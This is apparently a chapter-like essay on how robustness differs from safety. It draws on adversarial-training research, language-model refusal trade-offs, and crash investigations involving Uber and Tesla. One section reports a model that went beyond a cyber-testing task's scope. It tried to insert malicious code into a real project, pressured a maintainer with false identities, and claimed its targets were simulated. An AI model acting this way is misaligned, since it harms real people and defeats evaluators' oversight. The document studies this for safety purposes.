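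*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* distinguishes safety, which is about not causing harm, from robustness, which is about staying reliable in conditions that are less than ideal. The survey describes two ways in which a capable system can go wrong while remaining robust. In specification gaming, the system achieves its literal objective but violates the intention behind it. In goal misgeneralisation, its abilities carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. For example, a delivery robot might learn to go to the green door because every customer in training had one. In a new town where customers' doors are other colours, it would still navigate well but would go to the wrong houses.

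### The UK AI Security Institute's incident and replay

A recent incident is some evidence that current models can steadily pursue a task by harmful means. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

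According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate for this test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) found no real-world harm.

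One explanation is that the model had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. This would make the incident partly a robustness problem, since the model would have misread an unusual situation. Researchers at the institute tested this explanation by replaying the evaluation in simulation. They recorded what the model did and what it wrote in its reasoning, and asked it directly about the limits of the task (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

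Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Its written reasoning often included the claim, with invalid justifications, that the targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent problems in models from other companies.

Suppose, in Freiesleben and Grote's terms, that the target is a model's rate of attack and the modifier is whether the victims are real. In a safe model, the rate would fall to zero once the victims were real. Stability is desirable only in behaviour we want to keep. A good pedestrian detector, for example, has to change its output when the pedestrian leaves the road.

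The replay was a simulation, so a model that concluded this was correct, even if its reasons were bad. But in July the same kind of reasoning had led to actions against real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because nobody could safely rely on a model whose restraint depends on correctly guessing whether a victim is real.

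It is also debatable whether the model had a wrong objective, since it kept trying to find the data, as AISI had asked. Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints, which limit the acceptable ways of achieving it. This distinction fits the case better, because the model pursued the purpose but broke a constraint.

The test environment also mattered, because the same model without internet access could not have reached anyone outside the test, however it reasoned. AISI has since improved its containment and monitoring, on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. These are system safety measures, which work without making the model more robust or better aligned.

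### Robustness as behaving as intended

Many people would reply that none of these systems was robust. The Singapore Consensus calls for systems to keep behaving "as intended" under a broad range of circumstances, and the guidelines behind ALTAI use similar words. By that standard, a crossing that sends people into traffic is not robust, because nobody intended it to do that. A model that gets high scores from its grader in ways that harm its users is not robust either. Almost every example of a robust but unsafe system would no longer count as robust.

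The reply fits ordinary usage. Few people would praise the robustness of a machine that dependably does the wrong thing, and a buyer who asks for a robust system usually wants one that serves its purpose. But the definition now depends on knowing what somebody intended, which was in doubt in most of the cases above.

Mars Polar Lander's software followed its specification, as its programmers intended, but the spacecraft's designers also intended it to ignore the sensors until the last 40 metres, which it did not do. Whether the program was robust depends on whose intention counts, which is why Leveson and the review board could agree on the facts but describe it so differently. A model's developers and users can also want different things. AISI defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", and adds that this includes respecting the limits it has been given. The addition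 is sensible, but somebody still has to state those limits or show that the model should have inferred them.

A system that behaves as intended can still be unsafe, because the intention itself can be harmful. The malicious operator of a facial recognition system intends it to single people out, so if it does so in every kind of light, it is robust even under the stricter definition. Similarly, the owner of the chemical plant might know about the toxins and intend to keep releasing them because filters are expensive.

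One could close this gap by requiring the intentions to be good, including the intention not to harm anybody. Robustness would then imply safety, but only because safety would be part of its definition. To find out whether the pedestrian detector was robust to fog, an engineer would first have to find out whether the car was safe in fog. Engineers could no longer measure robustness separately and use it as evidence of safety.

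To apply the "as intended" definition, a tester has to write a specification that lists required and forbidden behaviour under stated conditions. That specification can be incomplete, like the one that left out the 12-metre rule. The definition is therefore acceptable as a statement of what people hope for, but it leaves open the difficult question of what was intended. It is clearer to ask separately whether behaviour stays the same when conditions change and whether it is the right behaviour, because the remedies differ. An engineer can improve the detector in fog with more foggy images, but the crossing software needs a different objective, and Mars Polar Lander needed one more line of code to clear the false record.

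### Often necessary, but not sufficient

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* argues that robustness is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. A system with a safe specification can still fail in operation if it cannot cope with noisy observations, faulty tools or gradual changes in its data. Robustness is not sufficient because a robust system can still exhibit specification gaming or goal misgeneralisation. The survey also accepts the system safety view that even a well-aligned model can become part of an unsafe system through its tools, its memory or the loop that feeds its outputs back to it.

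This is compatible with Leveson's claim that reliability is not necessary for safety, provided one specifies which part of the system must be robust. She denies that reliability is necessary in every case, and "often" leaves room for exceptions such as the weather forecast and the pilot. No single component has to be robust as long as something else prevents the harm, but the safety constraint itself, such as "no car stops on the rails", must hold under all the conditions the system is likely to meet. In that sense every safe system is robust in at least one respect, and one has to start from the harm and work back to the components to find out which. Dobbe likewise recommends setting safety goals for the whole system and then translating them into requirements for the model.

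Robustness is more often necessary for AI agents, which plan and act for themselves, because small errors can build up over many steps. Suppose an agent orders medical supplies in 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of going right. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If a separate check catches nine in ten errors before they have any effect, the chance rises to 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, without any improvement in the agent.

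The check has to be separate from the model that did the work, however. The survey warns that when an agent uses the same model to produce and review its work, the errors are correlated and the model may confirm its own mistakes. If the agent orders the wrong drug because it confused two similar names, the same model could easily repeat the confusion when it reviews the order. A pharmacist, or a program that compares the order with the prescription, would be more likely to notice the error.

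## Whether normal performance and resistance to attack go together

A single robustness score would be enough if systems that did well on one half of the two-part definition usually did well on the other. Researchers have tested this mainly by comparing clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, with attacked accuracy, which is accuracy on the same inputs after an attacker has altered them within a fixed limit. Attacked accuracy leaves out data poisoning and theft, so it measures only part of security.

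### Training against the worst change

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while they train it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an input such as an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the model's parameters. The loss L rises as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, δ is one of those changes, and E is the average over the data. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on x, while adversarial training minimizes the average loss after each x is altered by whichever change in S raises its loss most.

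In practice, the training program repeats three steps:

1. It adds a small random change to each image in a batch.
2. It calculates which way to move each pixel value to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Mądry and colleagues repeated this seven times per image in their main experiment.
3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images.

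That experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. With ordinary training, the network reached 95.2% clean accuracy. With adversarial training, its clean accuracy was 87.3% and its accuracy under the strongest attack tested was 45.8%. On handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much less, from 99.2% to 98.8%.

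One reason for the loss of accuracy is that the model has to give the right answer for every slightly altered version of an image, as well as for the image itself. The boundary between classes must bend around all these versions. Such complicated boundaries tend to work less well on new images, and *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) describes them as a widely accepted cause of the loss. The model also needs enough capacity to represent them. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, the networks gave every input the same answer, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

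### The dispute over whether the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, for some data, no training method can avoid the conflict between normal performance and resistance to attack. In their artificial problem, each item belongs to one of two classes. One strong clue points to the right class 95% of the time. Many weak clues are each nearly useless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. The attacker can change every clue slightly, enough to make the weak clues point to the wrong class but not enough to reverse the strong one.

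Suppose that in a set of 10,000 items, the strong clue points to the right class in 9,500 and the wrong class in 500. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes only 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of the 500 misleading items right by following the weak clues over the strong one. The attacker then reverses the weak clues. In the 9,500 items, the weak clues now point to the wrong class, while the strong clue still points to the right one. These items look just like the misleading ones did before the attack, so the classifier again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gets at most 1,900 items right. In the other 500, every clue points to the wrong class. Accuracy under attack is therefore at most 19%. A classifier that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without the attack.

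More data would not help, because the conflict is in the data itself. But *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that, under its own definition, the attack in a simplified version of this problem does not produce proper adversarial examples. This objection has some force, because after the attack an item looks like one that would nearly always belong to the other class, so it is questionable to count the original label as correct. Similarly, if someone erases the pedestrian from a picture, a pedestrian detector that reports an empty road has not made a mistake.

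Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether real images have this conflict. After setting aside a few duplicate or very noisy images, they found that the distance between classes was more than twice the usual attack limit in each of four image collections. In CIFAR-10, where the usual limit is 0.031 of a pixel value's full range, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 of that range in some pixel.

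Yang and colleagues also proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change of size up to r. It chooses the class with the closest member. An image changed by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from any other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, more than three times the attack limit. They concluded that the trade-off comes from current training methods. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, some defended models improved in both accuracy and resistance to attack.

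The proof's weakness is that building the classifier requires the location of every member of each class, including images nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect results on new images. CIFAR-10 also consists of carefully selected images, whereas a road camera will record people fading into fog, as in Hornischer's proof.

Later theory suggests that the tradeoff between clean accuracy and resistance to attack depends on the size of the attack. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, studied the gap in clean accuracy between the best ordinary classifier and the best attack-resistant one. In the worst case of their model, the gap grows with the square of the maximum attack size, so halving that size cuts the gap to about a quarter.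 For small enough attacks, a classifier could be nearly perfect both with and without an attack, though practical methods rarely achieve this.

Part of the remaining error may also come from the tests. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90% with larger models and more data. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of the images no longer matched their labels. The trade-off therefore need not hold for all data, but the methods developers use could still regularly produce it.

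### Recent results for images

The best evidence on current practice is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models. Papers on defences usually report a model's clean accuracy but not what the same design would achieve undefended. Bunzel matched 184 of the models with an undefended model of the same or similar design. The table shows averages for each test. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

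| Test and attack limit | Defended models | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy compared with undefended counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points |

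Only two models beat their counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison is imperfect because about half of the matches are approximate and the undefended models were trained with different recipes. The newest model dates from 2024. The ImageNet result is the most reliable because all 30 of its matches are exact.

In the same data, the two measures also rise together. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the ten models with the highest attacked accuracy average 93.7% clean accuracy, six points above the average for all 98. Better designs and more training data can raise both numbers. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that even extra unlabelled images can improve the trade-off. So the most resistant of several defended models may also be among the most accurate, though each is still less accurate than it would have been without the defence.

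Developers can also choose how to balance clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES, a widely used training method from 2019, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss based on how far an allowed change to the input can shift the model's prediction. A multiplier on the penalty controls how much weight stability gets relative to clean accuracy. *SORA* (2026) uses a multiplier of 6 for CIFAR-10.

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that giving unaltered CIFAR-10 images more weight in training affected two networks differently. In the smaller network, clean accuracy rose from 92.1% to 92.8%, and attacked accuracy at a limit of 8/255 rose from 43.5% to 44.9%. In the larger one, clean accuracy rose from 94.2% to 94.6%, but attacked accuracy fell from 48.3% to 46.6%. The differences are small, but they are a reason not to assume that one measure must fall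 whenever the other rises. Attacked accuracy also means little without the limit, since the smaller network scored 86.4% at 1/255 before the change, nearly twice its score at 8/255.

At a larger scale, adversarial training may reduce normal accuracy less. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) used it from the start on a version of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text. Their model scored 74.8% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and 60.0% under attack, while OpenAI's undefended CLIP scored 76.6% and 0%. The defended model was larger and learned from different data, so the 1.8-point difference on ordinary pictures doesn't isolate the effect of the defence. The results still show that models with high accuracy on ordinary pictures can have either no resistance to attack or a good deal of it.

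### Language models

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that adversarial training is less straightforward for language models, partly because the range of possible inputs is very large. Normal performance is also harder to define. A chatbot can avoid helping attackers by refusing every request, but it would then fail to help ordinary users too.

In the experiments reported in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a model's accuracy on unaltered text was a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. The models sorted texts into two classes, and an attack counted as successful only if the model had classified the text correctly beforehand, which separates lack of resistance from lack of ability. For film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. For spam,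 however, one model was easier to attack than another about 50 times smaller. In a task comparing word lengths, accuracy rose from about 88% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, with no apparent gain in resistance.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared how often 21 language models refused harmless requests with how often they gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.032). DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 29.71% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% and gave harmful answers to 0.30%. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both, at 0.80% and 0.16%, and Airavata did badly on both, at 40.70% and 11.70%.

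These results show that one rate does not help predict the other across models, but not what would happen if a developer strengthened a particular model's defences. The requests also came from fixed collections, whereas a determined attacker would adapt to each model. The models are smaller and older than today's leading ones.

Studies of particular defences come closer to answering that question, and the cost varies widely:

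- *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) tested ten models that search the web and write up what they find, after planting misleading pages. Defensive instructions made all ten more resistant, but also made their answers less useful. The usefulness scores come from searches that still included the planted pages, so they don't measure performance under normal conditions.
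- *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that its defences raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, while some versions did worse at coding and using software tools.
- In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), eight training steps cut the success rate of six attacks by 82% on average while preserving usefulness. In the main experiment, usefulness began to fall after 30 steps.
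- *AdvChain* (2025) trained two reasoning models to resist attacks. Their scores on three mathematics and coding tests changed by between +0.6 and −2.0 points, and they refused fewer harmless requests than models with conventional safety training.

The main drawback of the constitutional adapters was that harmless users got more refusals, which a mathematics score alone would not have shown. A language model's normal performance therefore needs several measures, even before anyone considers attacks.

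### Noise, weather and unfamiliar surroundings

A defence might still be worth using if it also protected against fog or a dirty lens. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues note in *A.I. Robustness* that such natural disturbances are more likely in real use than attacks. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, researchers usually test resistance to attacks by looking for the smallest change that misleads the model, and resistance to accidental changes by running the model on a standard set of damaged images. One common set, which *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) uses, has 15 kinds of damage, including fog, frost, blur and noise, each at five levels of severity.

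There is a good argument that resistance to random noise and resistance to attack should improve together. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same underlying cause. If random noise sometimes makes a classifier mislabel an image, there are misclassified images close to the original, and an attacker can find the closest one. Moving these errors further from the original should help against both noise and attack.

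The argument is weaker for natural changes that don't resemble noise. Suppose nearly all the pedestrians in a detector's training images are on zebra crossings. The stripes are then a spurious feature, meaning one that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not elsewhere. Small changes to pixels can disguise a distant person more easily than they can disguise bold stripes, so adversarial training may teach the detector to rely more on the stripes. It would then resist attacks better but miss more people on roads without crossings.

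Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found this effect in theory and experiments. Adversarial training increased reliance on spurious features when the total size of a change was limited. When the change to each pixel was limited instead, it did so only if the spurious features were larger in scale than the genuine ones. They also found that a spurious pattern can improve resistance to attack as long as it still holds in the test data. A good attack score may therefore partly reflect a shortcut that will fail in a new city. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that adversarial changes to the training data can help with distribution shift, depending on how easily the model can separate the classes and how strong the spurious pattern is.

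*Double Visual Defense* reports tests of a version of OpenAI's CLIP that an earlier team had given further adversarial training on ImageNet. The training hardly changed the model's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, which went from 75.5% to 74.9%, and the new model scored 42.5% under attack. But its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 19.8% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they tend to fool classifiers. It also fell from 68.9% to 39.6% on ObjectNet, which shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. Some of this loss may come from the extra training on ImageNet itself, rather than from the attacks used in it. Even so, anyone who looked only at the ordinary ImageNet score and the attack score would have thought the defence hardly affected normal performance.

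High clean accuracy doesn't determine how well a model handles accidental changes either. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that among models that combine several kinds of input, such as sound and pictures, the more accurate ones tended to remain more accurate when inputs were imperfect, but several of them lost accuracy faster. Classifiers A and B show the same pattern, since the better classifier also had the larger drop.

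### A failure on one input in a million

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on exactly one in a million of the pictures it could meet. If use is random, it will meet a failing picture about once per million pictures. The chance of at least one failure in n independent pictures is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ.

The chance is 0.1% for a test with 1,000 pictures and about 63% for a test with a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this formula, in which each query has its own probability of failure. They point out that companies test language models on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the models then process billions a day. At one failure per million, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures a day without any attacker.

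Such failures are at least somewhat predictable. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test query would cause a failure, then extrapolated the trend among the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it does not cover someone who studies the model and adapts their queries.

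Even if failing pictures are rare, an attacker who can calculate one can use it whenever they like. The strongest CIFAR-10 attack that Mądry and colleagues report needed only 20 steps. If the developers find and correct half of the failing pictures, accidents become half as common, but the attacker can still use any that remain.

Making errors under random noise much rarer gives only limited protection against attack, for geometric reasons. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Adding random noise with standard deviation σ to each value typically moves the image a distance of σ√3072, or about 55σ. Suppose the noise causes a wrong answer once in a million times, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near the image. The boundary is then about 4.75σ away. An attacker who moves the image straight to the boundary covers less than a tenth of the distance that the noise does,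 because the noise nearly always goes in a harmless direction. If the noise caused an error once in a hundred times, the boundary would be 2.33σ away, so making errors 10,000 times rarer only about doubles the distance the attacker has to cover. In this simplified model, Ford and colleagues are right that resistance to noise and resistance to attack improve together, but a classifier could perform very well in noise and still be easy to attack.

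### What this means for the definitions

The two-part definition works as a pair of requirements, since a buyer can reasonably insist on both, but it works badly as a single quantity. Bunzel declines to combine accuracy on clean inputs and accuracy under attack into one number because that hides information. The study of web-searching models likewise recommends keeping resistance, usefulness and compute use separate.

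The right balance between normal accuracy and resistance to attack depends on how a system is used. In Mądry and colleagues' figures, the undefended network is right on 95.2% of ordinary inputs, while the defended one is right on 87.3% of ordinary inputs and 45.8% of attacked ones. If every attack on the undefended network succeeds, and a share q of all inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes only when 45.8q is greater than 7.9(1 − q), or when q exceeds about 15%. Few systems face so many attacks. But if a mistake under attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the defence is worthwhile once q exceeds about 0.17%. Combining the two accuracies into one score would require assumptions about how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, and both differ from one buyer to the next.

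*Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes one measure for both attacks and natural shifts, and reports that it distinguishes between models better than accuracy does. A common measure would make results easier to compare, but developers would still have to report it separately for each kind of change. The proposed measure doesn't need correct labels, so it can't replace a measure of whether the answers are right.

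The evidence supports testing a model's resistance to accidents and its resistance to attacks separately, as Article 15 in effect requires. Developers should also repeat both tests after changing a model, since a defence against one can make the model more vulnerable to the other.

Intent is only a rough guide to which test to use, however. The statistical difference depends on whether something selects the inputs on which the model fails, which can happen without an attacker. Suppose a taxi company's route planner learns to prefer streets where its cars seldom brake. Some of those streets may be empty, but on others the cars' detector may be missing people. The planner would then send more cars to the streets where the detector fails most often, and a test on randomly chosen streets would underestimate the danger.

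## When a loss of robustness makes a system unsafe

When a pedestrian detector misses more people in fog, several other things have to go wrong before anyone gets hurt. Considering the probability of each failure separately makes it easier to see how much of the danger comes from the detector.

### The chain from fog to injury

Write C for a changed condition such as fog, W for a wrong output, A for a hazardous action, F for the failure of the safeguards and H for harm. The probability that a single encounter with a pedestrian passes through all five is

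P(C) × P(W | C) × P(A | C, W) × P(F | C, W, A) × P(H | C, W, A, F).

The bar means "given". The formula always holds, even if the events influence one another, provided that each probability takes account of everything before it. In the case of the car, with invented numbers:

- The car has to meet fog. If 2% of encounters happen in fog, P(C) is 0.02.
- The detector has to miss the person, which it does in 5% of foggy encounters. This is where the detector's robustness matters.
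- The car has to do something dangerous because of the miss, such as keeping its speed. Suppose it does so half the time, and is otherwise already stopping for a red light or a queue.
- The safeguards have to fail. Suppose the radar and the driver together fail to prevent a collision course 10% of the time.
- The person has to get hurt. Suppose 40% don't manage to jump aside.

The product is 0.00002, or one injury in 50,000 encounters. Steimers and Schneider (2022), in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, use a shorter version of this chain for workplaces. They base their estimate of the probability of harm on people's exposure to a hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. They also count severity, which the formula leaves out, as part of risk.

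The usual mistake with such a formula is to multiply by a safeguard failure rate measured in good conditions. If the driver can't see through the fog either, the safeguards might fail 50% of the time instead of 10%. The risk is then one injury in 10,000 encounters, five times the first estimate, although the detector works as well as before.

### Fallbacks and ordinary errors

Fog is only one route to an injury. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of people in clear weather, and that the car can recognise fog and hand over safely to the driver in 90% of foggy encounters. Over 10,000 encounters, the expected numbers are:

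| Weather | Encounters | Miss rate | Misses without handover | Misses with handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,800 | 0.1% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Fog | 200 | 5% | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 19.8 | 10.8 |

The handover improves safety as much as making the detector ten times better in fog would, without any change to the detector. A fallback plan can therefore make a fragile component tolerable.

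But the total falls by less than half, because 9.8 of the remaining 10.8 misses happen in clear weather. Perfecting the handover would prevent only one more miss, while halving the miss rate in clear weather would prevent 4.9. A company could even increase the total by concentrating on fog. If it retrained the detector to miss only 0.5% of people in fog, but the new version missed 0.2% in clear weather, the total without any handover would be 20.6, slightly more than at the start.

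The figure of 10.8 also assumes that the fog the car fails to recognise is no harder for the detector than the rest. If the 20 unrecognised encounters are instead the hardest ones, and the detector misses 25% of people in them, five misses remain in fog and the total rises to 14.8. The average miss rate in fog is still 5%, and the car still hands over in 90% of foggy encounters, but the fallback prevents only half of the misses in fog.

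Steimers and Schneider recommend models that can estimate their own uncertainty, so that a system can flag doubtful results for a person to check. One estimate is the distance between an input and the boundary where the model's answer would change. They warn that this distance means little in regions with few training examples, because the data hardly constrain where the boundary lies there. A detector trained on very few foggy pictures could therefore be confident but wrong in fog.

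To be safe, a handover must also happen early enough. Suppose a person becomes visible in fog at 50 metres and the driver needs two seconds to take over. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 28 metres in that time and, braking at 7 m/s², stops in another 14, with 8 metres to spare. At 80 km/h, it needs about 80 metres in total and hits the person. The handover is safe at the higher speed only if the car warns the driver about the fog before anyone appears in it. Some machines also have to do something before a person can take over. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a robot that works beside people and would first have to move its arm to a safe state.

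Too many warnings can also cause trouble, because drivers may stop taking them seriously. If the car mistakes clear air for fog in 1% of clear encounters, it hands over to the driver unnecessarily 98 times, compared with 180 times in real fog.

The same reasoning applies when the danger comes from failing to act. Imagine a model that warns nurses about patients with a serious infection. At the hospital that developed it, it misses 200 of every 1,000 such patients. At a second hospital, where staff enter laboratory results several hours later, it misses 400. If nurses at both hospitals notice nine in ten of the missed patients, the number nobody notices rises from 20 to 40. If nurses at the second hospital have learned to wait for the alarm and notice only seven in ten, the number rises to 120. Most of that increase comes from the change in the nurses' behaviour, which a test of the model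 alone would not detect.

According to Steimers and Schneider, how many missed detections are tolerable depends partly on whether the people at risk accepted that risk voluntarily. Pedestrians never chose the car's detector, which is a reason to hold the car to a stricter standard for their safety than for its buyer's.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo that drove itself under the supervision of an operator. The road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*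 (2019):

1. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). The software classified her as a vehicle.
2. Over the next four seconds, the classification changed several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". At each change the software ignored her earlier positions, and it predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the next lane.
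3. At 1.2 seconds, the software worked out that she was in the car's path. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay that Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms.
4. At 0.2 seconds, the delay ended. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
5. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. She had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked up about a second earlier.

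The changing labels are a loss of robustness on almost any definition, since the system kept classifying the same woman with the same bicycle differently. But the labels need not have mattered, because software that stored her past positions could have detected something moving steadily across the road, however it classified the object. Uber's designers had chosen to discard that history whenever the label changed, and they reversed the choice after the crash.

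It is also hard to call a pedestrian away from a crossing an unusual condition. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had occasionally met people crossing there and were trained for it. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian outside a marked crosswalk. The woman's crossing was outside "normal conditions" only in the sense that the designers had not provided for it, so this part of the failure was a design fault.

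Several safeguards could have saved her. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid possible interference between radars. When a British research organisation repeated the scenario on a closed course, using a dummy and a standard model of the same car, the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Uber had also reduced the number of operators per car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond.

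The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency, along with the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It reasoned that a system under development will have limitations like the software's fragility, and that how dangerous they are depends on the safeguards around the system. This seems right, because although the unstable labels started the sequence, design and oversight account for most of what followed.

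The investigators also described a link between two steps of the chain. People are poor at monitoring automation, and they are worse at noticing its failures when the failures are rare. Suppose a detector makes 20 errors in some period and the driver catches 80% of them, leaving four. If engineers halve the errors to ten and the driver, now more relaxed, catches only half, five remain, so improving the detector has made the car slightly more dangerous. Developers should measure how well people supervise the new version, because figures from the old one may no longer apply.

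### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The closest real case to the fog example is a current US inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the inquiry to a more advanced stage, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and mentions six more incidents that may be related. The alleged defect is in the fallback, software meant to detect when the cameras are impaired and warn the driver. Tesla added it when it began to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed,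 the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

If these concerns are correct, two steps of the chain failed for the same reason. Glare made it harder for the car to detect the road ahead, and the software that should have detected this problem did not do so in time. A car that also used radar would have had a sensor unaffected by glare, though radar has weaknesses of its own. Relying on one type of sensor is a design decision, separate from the loss of robustness, which is the drop in the cameras' performance. An investigator would have to know how the cars performed in clear air before ruling out ordinary error, because a system that sometimes misses the vehicle ahead in clear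 air will sometimes miss it in dust as well.

Human supervision could still have prevented the crashes. But NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that visibility had become too poor for FSD, or that they had to intervene. A driver who sees fog doesn't necessarily know whether it is too thick for the cameras.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the regulator. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. This is weak evidence that the update works, because those three crashes might still have happened. The analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six.

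NHTSA has raised concerns but has not concluded that the cars are defective. On 2 July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for more data, including the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction that comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue a warning. These are the right quantities to ask for, because the distances would indicate how much performance the system loses in fog and the times would indicate whether a driver would have time to respond.

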